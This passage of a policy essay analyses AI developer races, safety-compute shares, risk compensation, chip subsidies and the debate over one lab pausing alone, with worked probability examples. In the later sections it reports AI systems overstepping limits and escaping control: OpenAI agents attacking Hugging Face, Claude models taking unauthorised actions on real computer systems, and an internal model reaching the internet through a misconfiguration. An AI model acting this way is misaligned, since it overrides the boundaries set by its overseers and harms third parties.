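| Safety share rises from 5% to 10% | 58.9% | 65% | 67.5% | 25% |
| Safety share rises from 5% to 25% | 75% | 46% | 53.6% | 26% |
| Safety research 25% more productive | 61.3% | 63% | 66.1% | 26% |
| Safety research 50% more productive | 78.1% | 51.1% | 59.1% | 34% |
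| Safety research twice as productive | 95% | 31.6% | 44% | 29% |

In each case, faster racing cancels roughly a quarter to a third of the benefit, so the labs still end up safer than before. A common rule on speed would reduce the risk far more, to 4.1 percent with a 25 percent safety share.

The second and last rows describe an extreme race. A lab that puts 25 percent of its computing power into safety and 75 percent into capability research has none left to serve customers. The model leaves out income from customers, but a real company would need to use some of its computing power to earn that income, which would limit how far it could speed up.

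Less productive safety research also speeds up the race. When it is a quarter less productive than in the main case, labs raise their research share to 95 percent and the risk is 89 percent, because they learn too little by waiting. Whether better safety research speeds up the race therefore depends on how much danger remains and how quickly further research can reduce it, and Gan's results don't support a general rule that it does.

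### What changes if only one lab spends more

Gan changes all the labs at once in these tests, but the payoff formula shows how rivals would respond to a change at just one. When one lab becomes safer, a rival's chance of surviving rises by the same proportion whatever speed the rival chooses, so the rival is better off but its best speed stays the same. Rivals therefore have no reason to speed up if the safer lab stays on schedule and keeps its methods to itself.

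The safer lab may itself be tempted to hurry. If one lab raises its safety share to 25 percent and keeps its research share at 50 percent, the total risk falls to about 68 percent. If it also raises its research share to 75 percent, the total risk is about 69 percent, not counting any response from the other labs. The lab can avoid this extra risk by keeping to its old pace.

If the lab published its methods, its rivals would also be tempted to race faster. In the earlier illustration, universal adoption cut the risk from 75 to 50 percent. If faster racing cancelled a third of that reduction, the risk would be about 58 percent, still much lower than the 68.5 percent the lab achieves by keeping the methods to itself.

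Rivals could also use the published work as a reason to spend less on their own safety research. Gan's model holds safety shares fixed, so it doesn't include this response. If a rival only stops repeating experiments that the first lab has already done, little is lost. But if it cuts work on the particular faults of its own systems, the published methods may not make up for that lost work.

### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

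Risk compensation is economists' term for the tendency to take more risk when an activity becomes safer. It usually removes only part of the safety benefit, as with seat belts and bicycle helmets. In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) ask whether AI safety breakthroughs always lead to safer systems. In their model, companies choose between safer systems and more capable ones.

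Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains how competition can erase the benefit. Suppose researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it. Each company could then build the same system as before with less danger, or a more capable system with the same danger as before. It may choose the more capable system if its rivals will.

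Safety improvements are more likely to reduce risk if companies have already pushed performance as far as they practically can, because they cannot turn the extra safety into much extra performance. Oddly, this implies that a small safety improvement may help most when companies care little about safety. Somewhat careful companies have room to become more reckless, so only a large improvement is certain to make them safer overall.

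In some versions of the model, a breakthrough raises the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. That outcome requires a method that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for who wins the competition. Partial compensation seems the better default assumption, because companies have limited chips, staff and money and probably can't convert every improvement in safety into more capable systems.

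Safety research can help even when companies take enough extra risk to cancel out the safety it adds, because it shows them how dangerous their systems are. One reader of *Notes on risk compensation* argues that many kinds of technical safety work give companies a shared understanding of the risk, which makes it less likely that one unusually optimistic company will press ahead.

### Cheaper chips and subsidies

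A developer can influence its rivals' safety through the chip market too. If it buys fewer chips, the price may fall for everyone else. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. They write the two as

performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α × performance^(−θ).

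Safety here means the odds against a developer causing a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 10 percent risk. A and B measure how productive each kind of work is, α and β measure how quickly it improves with more computing power, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

If a developer doubles its computing power for both safety and performance, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the risk starts at 10 percent. If θ is 1.5, the risk rises to 11.7 percent, because the added performance reduces safety by more than the added safety work increases it. If θ is 0.5, the risk falls to 8.5 percent. Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when identical developers choose how much computing power to buy. More expensive chips make them safer only if θ is greater than α/β. The chips that a restrained developer leaves for its rivals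 could therefore make those rivals either safer or more dangerous.

Subsidising chips for a more careful developer doesn't always help either. A small subsidy can make it spend more on performance or make its rivals neglect safety to keep up. A very large one reduces the risk almost to nothing, because the developer gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. Jensen and colleagues also compare subsidies for developers who disagree about how hard safety is. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more careful developer is better when the disagreement is large, but often reduces safety when it is small.

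These results come from solving the model for many sets of numbers, not from a general proof. The developers in the model care about safety only because a disaster would cost them money and spoil their winnings, and Jensen and colleagues note that a developer who cared purely about safety would behave differently. The results are a good reason not to assume that helping a somewhat safer lab makes the world safer, but they are a weak basis for predicting what a particular lab would do.

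### What developers spend on safety

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research computing power from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company also uses computing power to serve customers, so safety's share of the total is lower, probably close to the 5 percent in Gan's model.

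This is a rough estimate for a single week. Gan reports that it relies on best-effort labels and that Anthropic manages its computing power as one pool rather than planning it by task. Anthropic also cautions that safety research tends to need less computing power than training frontier models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The share could therefore understate the proportion of time Anthropic's researchers spend on safety. Moving staff to safety work might also matter more than moving chips.

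Even so, the figure is far below some proposals. Gan cites a 2024 call by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. OpenAI pledged a fifth, but only of the computing power it had secured by 2023, spread over four years, and it broke that pledge. A company's computing power grows quickly, so a fifth of what it had at one date can soon be a small share of its total.

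Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes such figures as a way for the public to follow what labs are doing. Comparable reports from several companies would show whether one company's extra spending leads others to spend more or less. The January 2026 analysis *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counts companies' publications instead. Publications are easier for outsiders to see, but a company can publish many safety papers and use few of the methods in its products.

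### Do rivals adopt safety methods?

Some evidence suggests that companies copy one another's safety policies. *Two Anthropics* points out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework resemble Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to how capable its models are. But large companies facing similar pressure from regulators might have developed similar policies anyway. *Two Anthropics* also suggests that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a stronger commercial competitor.

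Similar documents are weak evidence that companies are similarly safe. Publishing methods helps only if rivals use them in training and testing and the methods reduce the danger. Researchers could check this by recording when a company publishes a method, when competitors start using it and whether their models then do better on independent tests. They would also need to find out whether the competitors were already working on the same idea.

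### Can safety research speed up capability?

Some safety methods also make products better, which gives rivals a strong reason to adopt them. Training models on human feedback, for example, makes the models more reliable. But this reliability may also make rivals comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would. The methods that spread most easily may therefore be the ones that speed up the race most.

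AI systems that do safety research raise the same problem. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that its model Claude, without human direction, trained other models to do better on tests of failures such as deception and flattery. This could make safety research much more productive, but a system that can do this can probably help train more capable models too. Anthropic also acknowledges that the success of alignment research is extremely hard to measure, so better test results may exaggerate the gain in safety.

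Gan finds that whether safety work also improves capability matters more to a regulator than uncertainty about how productive safety research is. The regulator in the model must set one lab's spending in advance, without knowing which of 13 descriptions of safety research is correct. The best fixed plan comes within 0.15 percentage points of the lowest risk achievable with full knowledge if safety work doesn't improve capability, but the gap can reach 5.9 points if it does. In that case, the regulator could have set safety spending higher, because the safety work itself makes up some of the lost progress. For a lab in a race, however, the capability gains bring dangerous systems closer, and publishing the work could also bring its rivals closer to building them.

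## Could one developer's pause increase the danger?

Unlike spending more on safety, pausing takes a developer out of the race, which may go on without it. If that developer was the most careful competitor, its absence could leave the world in more danger.

Suppose that three labs are equally likely to build the first powerful AI system and that only the first system could cause a catastrophe. The safest lab's system would have a 20 percent chance of causing one, and the other two labs' systems would have 40 and 60 percent chances. The overall risk is the average, 40 percent. If the safest lab leaves and the other two are equally likely to finish first, the risk rises to 50 percent. The table also shows what happens if a different lab leaves, or if each lab could independently cause a catastrophe.

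| Lab that leaves | Risk if only the first system matters | Risk if every lab can cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 81% |
| The safest (20%) | 50% | 76% |
| The middle one (40%) | 40% | 68% |
| The most dangerous (60%) | 30% | 52% |

Leaving raises the risk in only one of these six cases. But that case may be common, because a voluntary pause appeals most to developers who already worry about catastrophe. Williams's chemist George was in a similar position, since the scientist who would replace him had fewer scruples.

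The 10-point rise is the safest lab's one-in-three chance of finishing first times the 30-point gap between its risk and the average risk of the other two. A safe lab's leaving raises the risk more if that lab is also ahead. If it had a one-in-two chance of finishing first and the others had one in four each, its leaving would raise the risk from 35 to 50 percent.

These figures don't account for delay. With fewer labs in the race, the first system probably arrives later. If the two remaining labs used the extra months to cut their own risks by a fifth, the overall risk would return to 40 percent.

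### Saving a lead for later

A leading developer can use its lead to pause now, or keep the lead and pause when its systems are more dangerous. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes a plan of the second kind for a world where governments fail to agree on a global pause. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause together, and the pause would last as long as their joint lead over the nearest company that doesn't. They would "burn the lead" on alignment research, then release a superintelligent system, hopefully an aligned one, just before the others caught up. Alexander calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one for such a world.

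The reason for waiting is that researchers could study and use AI systems on the brink of superintelligence. A company with a three-month lead that stopped today would spend those months on much weaker models, and would then have no lead left. The economist Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, also thinks that companies need a lead to afford costly precautions, such as closer monitoring during training or a delay when something looks risky. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so on his view a pause now would use up the lead before it was needed. (An AI company, Mechanize, sponsored his post, though he says that his views are independent.)

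Gan's model of a single lab gives only limited support for waiting to pause. In that model, an early pause did more good than a late one unless much of the early safety knowledge stopped being useful and better AI models made safety research far more productive. A company that pauses just short of superintelligence already has a very dangerous system on its computers while it looks for ways to control it.

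The lead a developer saves for a later pause may also be small. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a critical essay by a pseudonymous writer, describes Anthropic's apparent plan as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing for alignment research. CA23 expects the company's lead at that point to be less than a month. This is plausible given the measured leads among American developers, which range from nothing to about three months, though a company that keeps its best models private could be further ahead than outsiders can see.

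A short lead weakens both sides of the argument. If Anthropic were only a few weeks ahead, it would give up little by pausing now, because it would have only those weeks to use later. But the pause would also gain only a few weeks before a rival caught up.

The effect of a pause also depends on who takes over the lead. Suppose two companies would each finish a dangerous system in January and a third would finish one in April. If one of the first two pauses now and falls behind, the other is still three months ahead of the third. It can use those months for safety work, so the pause wastes them only if the new leader would rather keep racing.

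### Losing influence

A developer that falls behind may also lose influence over its competitors. Amodei says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few people have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company but still works somewhat for others.

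Commercial success may also help a company influence the law. CA23 opposes Anthropic's strategy but grants that the company's success is extremely useful for this, and that it has probably made some competitors' safety practices better than they would have been. As a possible example, Amodei points out that Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and that a White House accord then advocated similar steps across the industry. But the order of events doesn't show that Anthropic's commitment caused the government to advocate those steps. The commitment also didn't depend on training a new model, so a company could have made it during a pause.

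How much influence a developer loses by pausing depends on how long the pause lasts. Customers and recruits are unlikely to forget a company in six weeks, but after two years without a competitive model it would have much less to offer them. Closing dramatically could give a company more influence than staying in business. *A Frontier AI Company Should Shut Down* argues that if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because it feared human extinction, governments would have to take the danger seriously. But a company can only do this once, and afterwards it would have no say when officials wrote the details of a law.

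### The argument about a sudden jump

An older objection is that a pause increases the danger once it ends. Nora Belrose argued against government pauses partly on this ground in the 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. If governments stopped companies from training larger models but let chip makers carry on, chips would keep improving. Belrose expected the computing power that a given sum could buy to double every two and a half years, which makes it 16 times greater after ten years. Companies could use all of that extra power as soon as the pause ended, and AI could improve very suddenly.

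Belrose thought almost all the danger of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from sudden jumps in capability. When each system is only a little more capable than the last, researchers can find and correct its faults, and use well-tested older systems to help check it. After a large jump, they might have no chance to correct a mistake.

At Belrose's rate, the computing power a dollar buys would grow by only about 15 percent in six months. A paused lab that kept buying chips could restart with a much larger increase, and in Gan's model it would have twice as many chips. But if only one lab pauses, its rivals use new chips as they arrive and release intermediate models. The returning lab might improve greatly on its own last model, but it would mostly be catching up with systems that others had already studied. The objection is therefore stronger against a pause by every developer than against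 a pause by one.

The argument that a pause could increase the danger also assumes that progress would otherwise be gradual, as Belrose expected in 2023. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If he is right, continuing without a pause could itself cause a sudden jump.

Belrose also worried that alignment researchers would make little progress if they could work only with models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. Amodei also thinks that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much, but that this has changed. Belrose's other worry was that the researchers who cared least about safety would move to places without a pause. A lab that pauses alone could also lose staff to its rivals, especially people who joined to build the most capable systems.

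### "Stop unilaterally, raise awareness"

In November 2026 these arguments became part of a public dispute among people who mostly agree that AI could cause a catastrophe. The dispute began with Alexander's essay, published on October 31. He uses "SURA", short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", for the view that a company worried about alignment has a moral duty to stop even if it expects the race to continue. On this view, worried employees should also resign, whatever their job and however their company compares with its competitors, and worried countries should restrict AI even if others don't.

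Alexander's first choice is a global pause, ideally lasting decades, which he calls Plan A. The joint pause by leading companies is his fallback, Plan C. Before about 2023, he says, people concerned about AI safety thought a global pause unlikely and mainly prepared for Plan C. He thinks they were right to put more effort into a global pause after ChatGPT drew the public's attention, but that they have now gone too far. Some, he thinks, would ruin Plan C for a tiny improvement, or none, in the chance of a global pause.

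Plan A needs public concern, informed politicians and technology to check that countries keep an agreement. Plan C needs companies that take alignment seriously to be well ahead, have good alignment teams and actually stop when the time comes. If all such companies stopped now and their worried employees resigned, Plan C would lack the companies and teams it needs.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that a global pause may well fail and considers this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that calls to stop do much harm to the fallback, Plan C. He thinks the effect would be bad if every worried company obeyed them completely, but he tentatively expects a little more pressure, in reasonable forms, to help even Plan C. For example, even if a campaign for Anthropic to close failed, it might lead the company to spend more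 on safety or make politicians more willing to regulate its competitors.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) objects that Alexander attacks a weak version of a unilateral pause, and says that Alexander admits this late in his post. In Irving's version, a leading lab announces that it has stopped all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and resumes them if the other labs don't follow. In the meantime, it moves staff to alignment research and product improvement to avoid layoffs. The lab defines the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with every competitor. It then works with others to improve the definition.

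This plan would avoid several of the problems described above. The company would keep its alignment team and continue earning money, and if no other developer followed its example, it would return to the race before falling too far behind.

### How likely must rivals be to follow?

Much of the disagreement fits into a simple calculation. Let q be the probability that a developer's pause leads its rivals to pause too. If they follow, the risk of catastrophe falls by g percentage points. If they don't, it rises by c points. The expected change in risk is

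(1 − q)c − qg.

The pause lowers the expected risk when this is below zero, which happens if

q > c / (c + g).

In the example with three labs, c is 10, because the risk rises from 40 to 50 percent when the safest lab leaves for good. Suppose that if the other labs followed, researchers could use the time to reduce the risk from 40 to 10 percent, so g is 30. The pause is worthwhile if the probability that the others follow is above 10/40, or 25 percent.

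Suppose that the lab returns to the race if nobody follows, and that the interruption cuts its chance of finishing first from 33 to 27 percent. The risk rises only to about 42 percent, so c is 2. The pause is then worthwhile if q is above 2/32, or about 6 percent.

A temporary pause could be less persuasive than an open-ended one, because rivals might wait for it to end. But it would not need to be as persuasive to reduce the risk by the same amount. A temporary pause with a 12.5 percent chance of getting rivals to pause too would lower the expected risk by 2 points, as much as an open-ended pause with a 30 percent chance. The prospect of the lab's return might even encourage rivals to stop, since they would know that racing on could not keep them in the lead.

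The formula also assumes that the only alternative to pausing is to carry on as before. A developer could instead promise to pause if its rivals do, and it would lose nothing if they refused. Suppose a real, reversible pause has a 20 percent chance of persuading them and so lowers the expected risk by 4.4 points. A promise with about a 15 percent chance of persuading them would lower it as much. Anyone who prefers promises, as Alexander does, has to believe that they would persuade rivals nearly as often as a real pause would.

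Irving thinks promises are harder to obtain than this suggests. A company that makes one commits to acting later on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and how they would respond, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. But his own plan has a similar weakness, since the paused lab must judge whether the others have paused too before it decides whether to resume. The lab could make that decision easier by announcing in advance exactly what the others would need to do and by what date.

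### Which numbers are in dispute?

Alexander thinks that q is very small for the proposals he criticises and that c is large, because a failed pause would waste the best chance of making superintelligence safe. The argument that one company's closure would shock governments into action implies a much higher q, but not all supporters of a global halt accept it. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, could not save the world by trying to shut his company down, because OpenAI and its investor Microsoft would oppose him and might replace him. This opposition is a reason to ask governments for a halt, but investors would probably resist a shorter pause less than a closure.

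People also disagree about c. Decker expects trailing companies to catch up with a paused leader and take greater risks, which would make c large. If CA23 is right that Anthropic will have less than a month to spend, its pause would lose little of the time Plan C depends on, so c would be smaller.

c could even be negative, which means that a lone pause would lower the risk without any response from rivals. This happens in the table above if each lab can cause a catastrophe independently, because the risk falls from 81 to 76 percent when the safest lab leaves. In Gan's model of three equally dangerous labs, one lab's slowdown lowers the risk by 14 points if its rivals carry on as before. In such cases a pause is worthwhile even if q is zero. Someone who is sure that nobody will follow still has to ask whether the danger comes only from the first system or from every lab.

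The last number, g, depends on what people would do with the time. Anyone who thinks, as Decker does, that AI will not be able to kill everyone for at least three years will expect less from a pause now than from one nearer the danger. The argument about a sudden jump also applies to g, because unused chips would pile up if every lab stopped. If this reduced g from 30 to 10 while c stayed at 10, the others would need to be at least 50 percent likely to follow.

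The formula includes only the risk of catastrophe, but a pause would also delay medicines and other benefits. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) says she thinks the harm from slowing AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from slowing it too little. She also thinks a society that stopped would be unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. Both points address the fear that a halt would deprive the world of AI's benefits, but not Alexander's main worry that stopping alone could make catastrophe more likely.

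### Can every developer reason this way?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raises a different objection in *Contra Scott on SURA (2026)*. He thinks Plan C is in practice the same as openly nationalist calls for America to win the AI race. In both cases, people reason that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, so they should build it before the bad guys do, but their rivals can reason the same way.

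Buterin takes his standard from Alexander's own earlier essays, which distinguished symmetric weapons from asymmetric ones. A symmetric weapon, such as violence, works equally well for good and bad people, while an asymmetric one, such as honest debate, favours whoever has the better evidence. Racing for a lead is symmetric, since chips and clever engineers help a reckless company as much as a careful one. Buterin wants people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that, and racing fails this test because the world would be a bad one if every side raced because it trusted itself most.

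In the three-lab example, suppose that every lab's system has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, but each lab believes that its own risk is 20 percent and each rival's is 50 percent. Each lab then expects the total risk to rise from 40 to 50 percent if it pauses alone, when it would actually stay at 40. If g is 30, each lab will pause only if it sees at least a 25 percent chance that the others will follow, although any chance above zero would be enough to justify pausing.

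*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes at length Alexander's reply, in which he repeats that he would most like everyone to agree on a pause. His second choice is an agreement to pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. He accepts that they may fail to agree, but he does not think that people who have tried and failed to strike a bargain should then press the better side to surrender. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and would not want their candidates to drop out and hand the election to the Republicans. Nor would he ask Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs, or good people to leave Twitter to the bad ones.

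These comparisons are a good argument against the idea that a careful developer should always do what it wants everyone to do. Glover made the same point about a country that disarms alone. The comparisons work less well against Irving's pause, which is more like a ceasefire that ends if the other side keeps shooting. Alexander's reply also doesn't resolve Buterin's worry about self-trust, because almost everyone in a war believes their own side is better.

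Pace objects that a careful AI company is itself building AI that could kill everyone. He imagines drug cartels in Mexico arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arming to overthrow it first, planning to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. If the government stopped the cartels, it presumably should not reward the citizens. In another example, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would cause human extinction, and one country builds up its arsenal because another is doing so.

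Pace is right that the lesser evil may still add to the danger, which Alexander's example of voting for the Democrats leaves out. But a government can arrest both groups, while an AI company cannot stop its rivals. Pace's examples give governments a good reason to restrain careful and reckless companies alike, but they are less useful to a careful company whose government restrains neither. In his final example, which is closer to that company's position, an employer has switched from safety work to building a doomsday device because it has better people than its competitor. Whether an employee should leave depends partly on whether the employer could make the competitor's device less dangerous. In the case of AI, Amodei thinks it could, because he expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

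### Is the pausing developer really the safer one?

The case against a lone pause depends heavily on the pausing lab being safer than whoever takes its place. There is some evidence that Anthropic is safer. CA23 calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but considers it obvious that Anthropic's models misbehave less than OpenAI's in everyday ways. But Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has had less severe incidents similar to the one in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He thinks every leading company should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

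If the safest lab is only slightly safer than the others, its absence matters much less. With risks of 35, 40 and 45 percent, the average is still 40 and rises to only 42.5 if the safest lab leaves for good. If g is 30, the pause is worthwhile when the others are more than about 8 percent likely to follow, compared with 25 percent in the original example.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the best available lab may still not be good enough. He thinks Anthropic looks good if alignment is difficult but within reach of its methods, but that things look grim whichever company finishes first if the problem is much harder. Suppose three labs are equally likely to finish first, and there is a 50 percent chance that the problem is beyond all of them, so the first system is certain to cause a catastrophe. Otherwise, their risks are 20, 40 and 60 percent. The overall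 risk is then 70 percent, and it rises to 75 percent if the safest lab leaves. Its departure adds 5 percentage points of risk instead of 10, because half the time its greater care would have made no difference.

Good behaviour in today's models is therefore weak evidence about the gap that matters, which concerns much more capable systems and includes whether a company would stop when it saw signs of danger and whether it could keep thieves from stealing its models. Outside evaluators with similar access to several companies could compare how each one handles warnings, how often it delays a model at its own expense, and whether its safety methods still work as its models improve. These comparisons would be more convincing than each company's opinion of itself and would help show whose pause would do the most good.

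Even a developer that is clearly safer than its rivals may have to do more than keep racing. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one could do it more safely than others. But he says that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. For instance, a company that continues because nobody else will stop could state publicly what its rivals would have to do for it to stop. If it won't, outsiders have less reason to believe that it continues because of its rivals.

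## What has happened when developers held back?

Since 2019, AI developers have withheld models, paused training and promised to slow down under certain conditions. These cases can show how rivals respond to restraint, but only if it is clear what the developer gave up and what its rivals would have done anyway.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI worried that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it first released a much smaller version. It released two larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI withheld the full model for almost nine months, but it continued its own research. GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, followed in 2020.

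In August, before OpenAI's November release, two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-size version, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI's nine-month delay therefore kept such a model from the public for only six months, until the first people willing to publish a copy caught up.

Other groups followed OpenAI's example. Shortly before Gokaslan and Cohen published, OpenAI reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that none had released a full-size version. It also reported that the company Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had adopted staged releases. This is good evidence that restraint can spread, although these groups gave up little by waiting because they had no competing product to sell.

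In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2. That could mean that the slow release gave people time to prepare, or that the model was never very dangerous.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers have since stated in advance how their rivals' conduct would affect their own. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, then announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. A less careful rival could therefore still lead OpenAI to weaken its safeguards, though not to the rival's level.

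Anthropic's earlier scaling policy required it to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's safety controls. The Indian news site Firstpost reports that Anthropic removed this requirement in the third version of the policy, published in 2026. In an appendix to the new version, Anthropic makes a narrower commitment to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" if it has a lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay would last until Anthropic can make that argument or no longer has a lead.

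This pause is conditional and would end if other developers didn't follow. Anthropic would stop only for as long as stopping gained time, so the commitment requires little or nothing of it when the leading companies are equally advanced, as they were in October 2026.

In June 2026 Anthropic described the other kind of conditional pause, which starts only if others also stop. It called for systems that would let developers check whether others around the world had stopped or slowed. If such systems existed, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation, *Anthropic Calls For Slowdown In Global AI Development*).

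"Expect" is weaker than "promise", and the condition is hard to meet. Anthropic added that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop on the same terms. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think the statement was "a genuine call to slow down". Anthropic's later conduct is some evidence against his view, since in November it delayed a model without a verified promise from anyone.

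OpenAI took a different position that week, saying that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately decide the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It withheld the model from the public and gave access to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The participants, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, could use it to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had an equally good tool. Anthropic gave up selling the model to most of its customers, but it had already built the model and could still use it.

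OpenAI had a similarly capable model, GPT-5.5, within weeks, but the best open-weight model still hadn't quite caught up in October. Defenders therefore had at least six months before attackers could download an equally capable model. Project Glasswing accounts for only part of this delay, because Anthropic doesn't let people download its models even when it sells access to them. The programme itself kept attackers from using Mythos Preview through Anthropic's service while defenders had a head start.

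In a June essay, Amodei called Mythos Preview perhaps the most emblematic example of recent evidence that had made AI's power and risks undeniable. He wrote that measures such as transparency laws and export controls had previously felt like all that was possible. If the model changed the political debate, its abilities probably mattered more than the decision to withhold it. A company that had stopped before building it would not have produced this evidence.

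In a June post that Willison (2026) quotes, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested that the lab with the best model should let everyone else use it but agree not to use it for its own frontier research. This was the reverse of what Anthropic was doing. Howard argued that under his proposal the frontier would, by definition, stop advancing. He overstated this, since rivals could use the model to build a better one. But he was right that withholding a model from others doesn't slow the frontier if its owner uses it to build the next one.

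### Pauses after accidents

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training several times. The first three pauses in the table mainly affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

| Pause | What stopped | How long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, with the largest planned run still on hold afterwards | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and a new model showed signs of critical cyberattack skills |
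| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some of it | Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until October 1 | An internal model got onto the internet |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A decision to require better security and alignment, with no incident |

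OpenAI's September pause lasted between about eleven days and four weeks. The length is uncertain because KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report, dates the incident to September 2, while other reports date it to September 20.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products during the summer pause. Even so, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI's new monitoring systems will also keep using computing power after the pause. It estimates that they need about 20 percent as much as running the models they monitor.

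On August 14, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed its planned safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Around the end of the month, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some training too.

The dates suggest that Anthropic was not following OpenAI's lead, and each company had its own reason to stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents that the company reported on July 30 and another that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the pause came after these incidents and lasted several weeks, and that most of the work had resumed by September 1. The pause therefore probably began before OpenAI's announcement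 or very soon after it.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the pauses to *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from employees. The letter may have made it easier for executives to announce a pause, but the accidents are a simpler explanation. The companies also had other reasons to be careful. Several senior safety staff had already left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of its researchers would have left without a pause.

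OpenAI stayed in the lead despite the pauses. In October its GPT-6 Astra tied with Anthropic's best model on Epoch AI's index. Pausing part of the work for a few weeks may do little harm to a developer's position, but this case is a poor test because Anthropic had paused some of its training in the same period.

It is also unclear how much the extra time improved safety. OpenAI tightened its security in August, yet an internal model got onto the internet in September by exploiting a misconfiguration. OpenAI then barred internet access during frontier training. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another outside group, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The new controls may have prevented other escapes, but two weeks was not enough to fix the problem. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not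 ad hoc decisions to slow down.

### The September endorsements

On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) summarises its three steps: AI companies would bring in outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones as far as possible.

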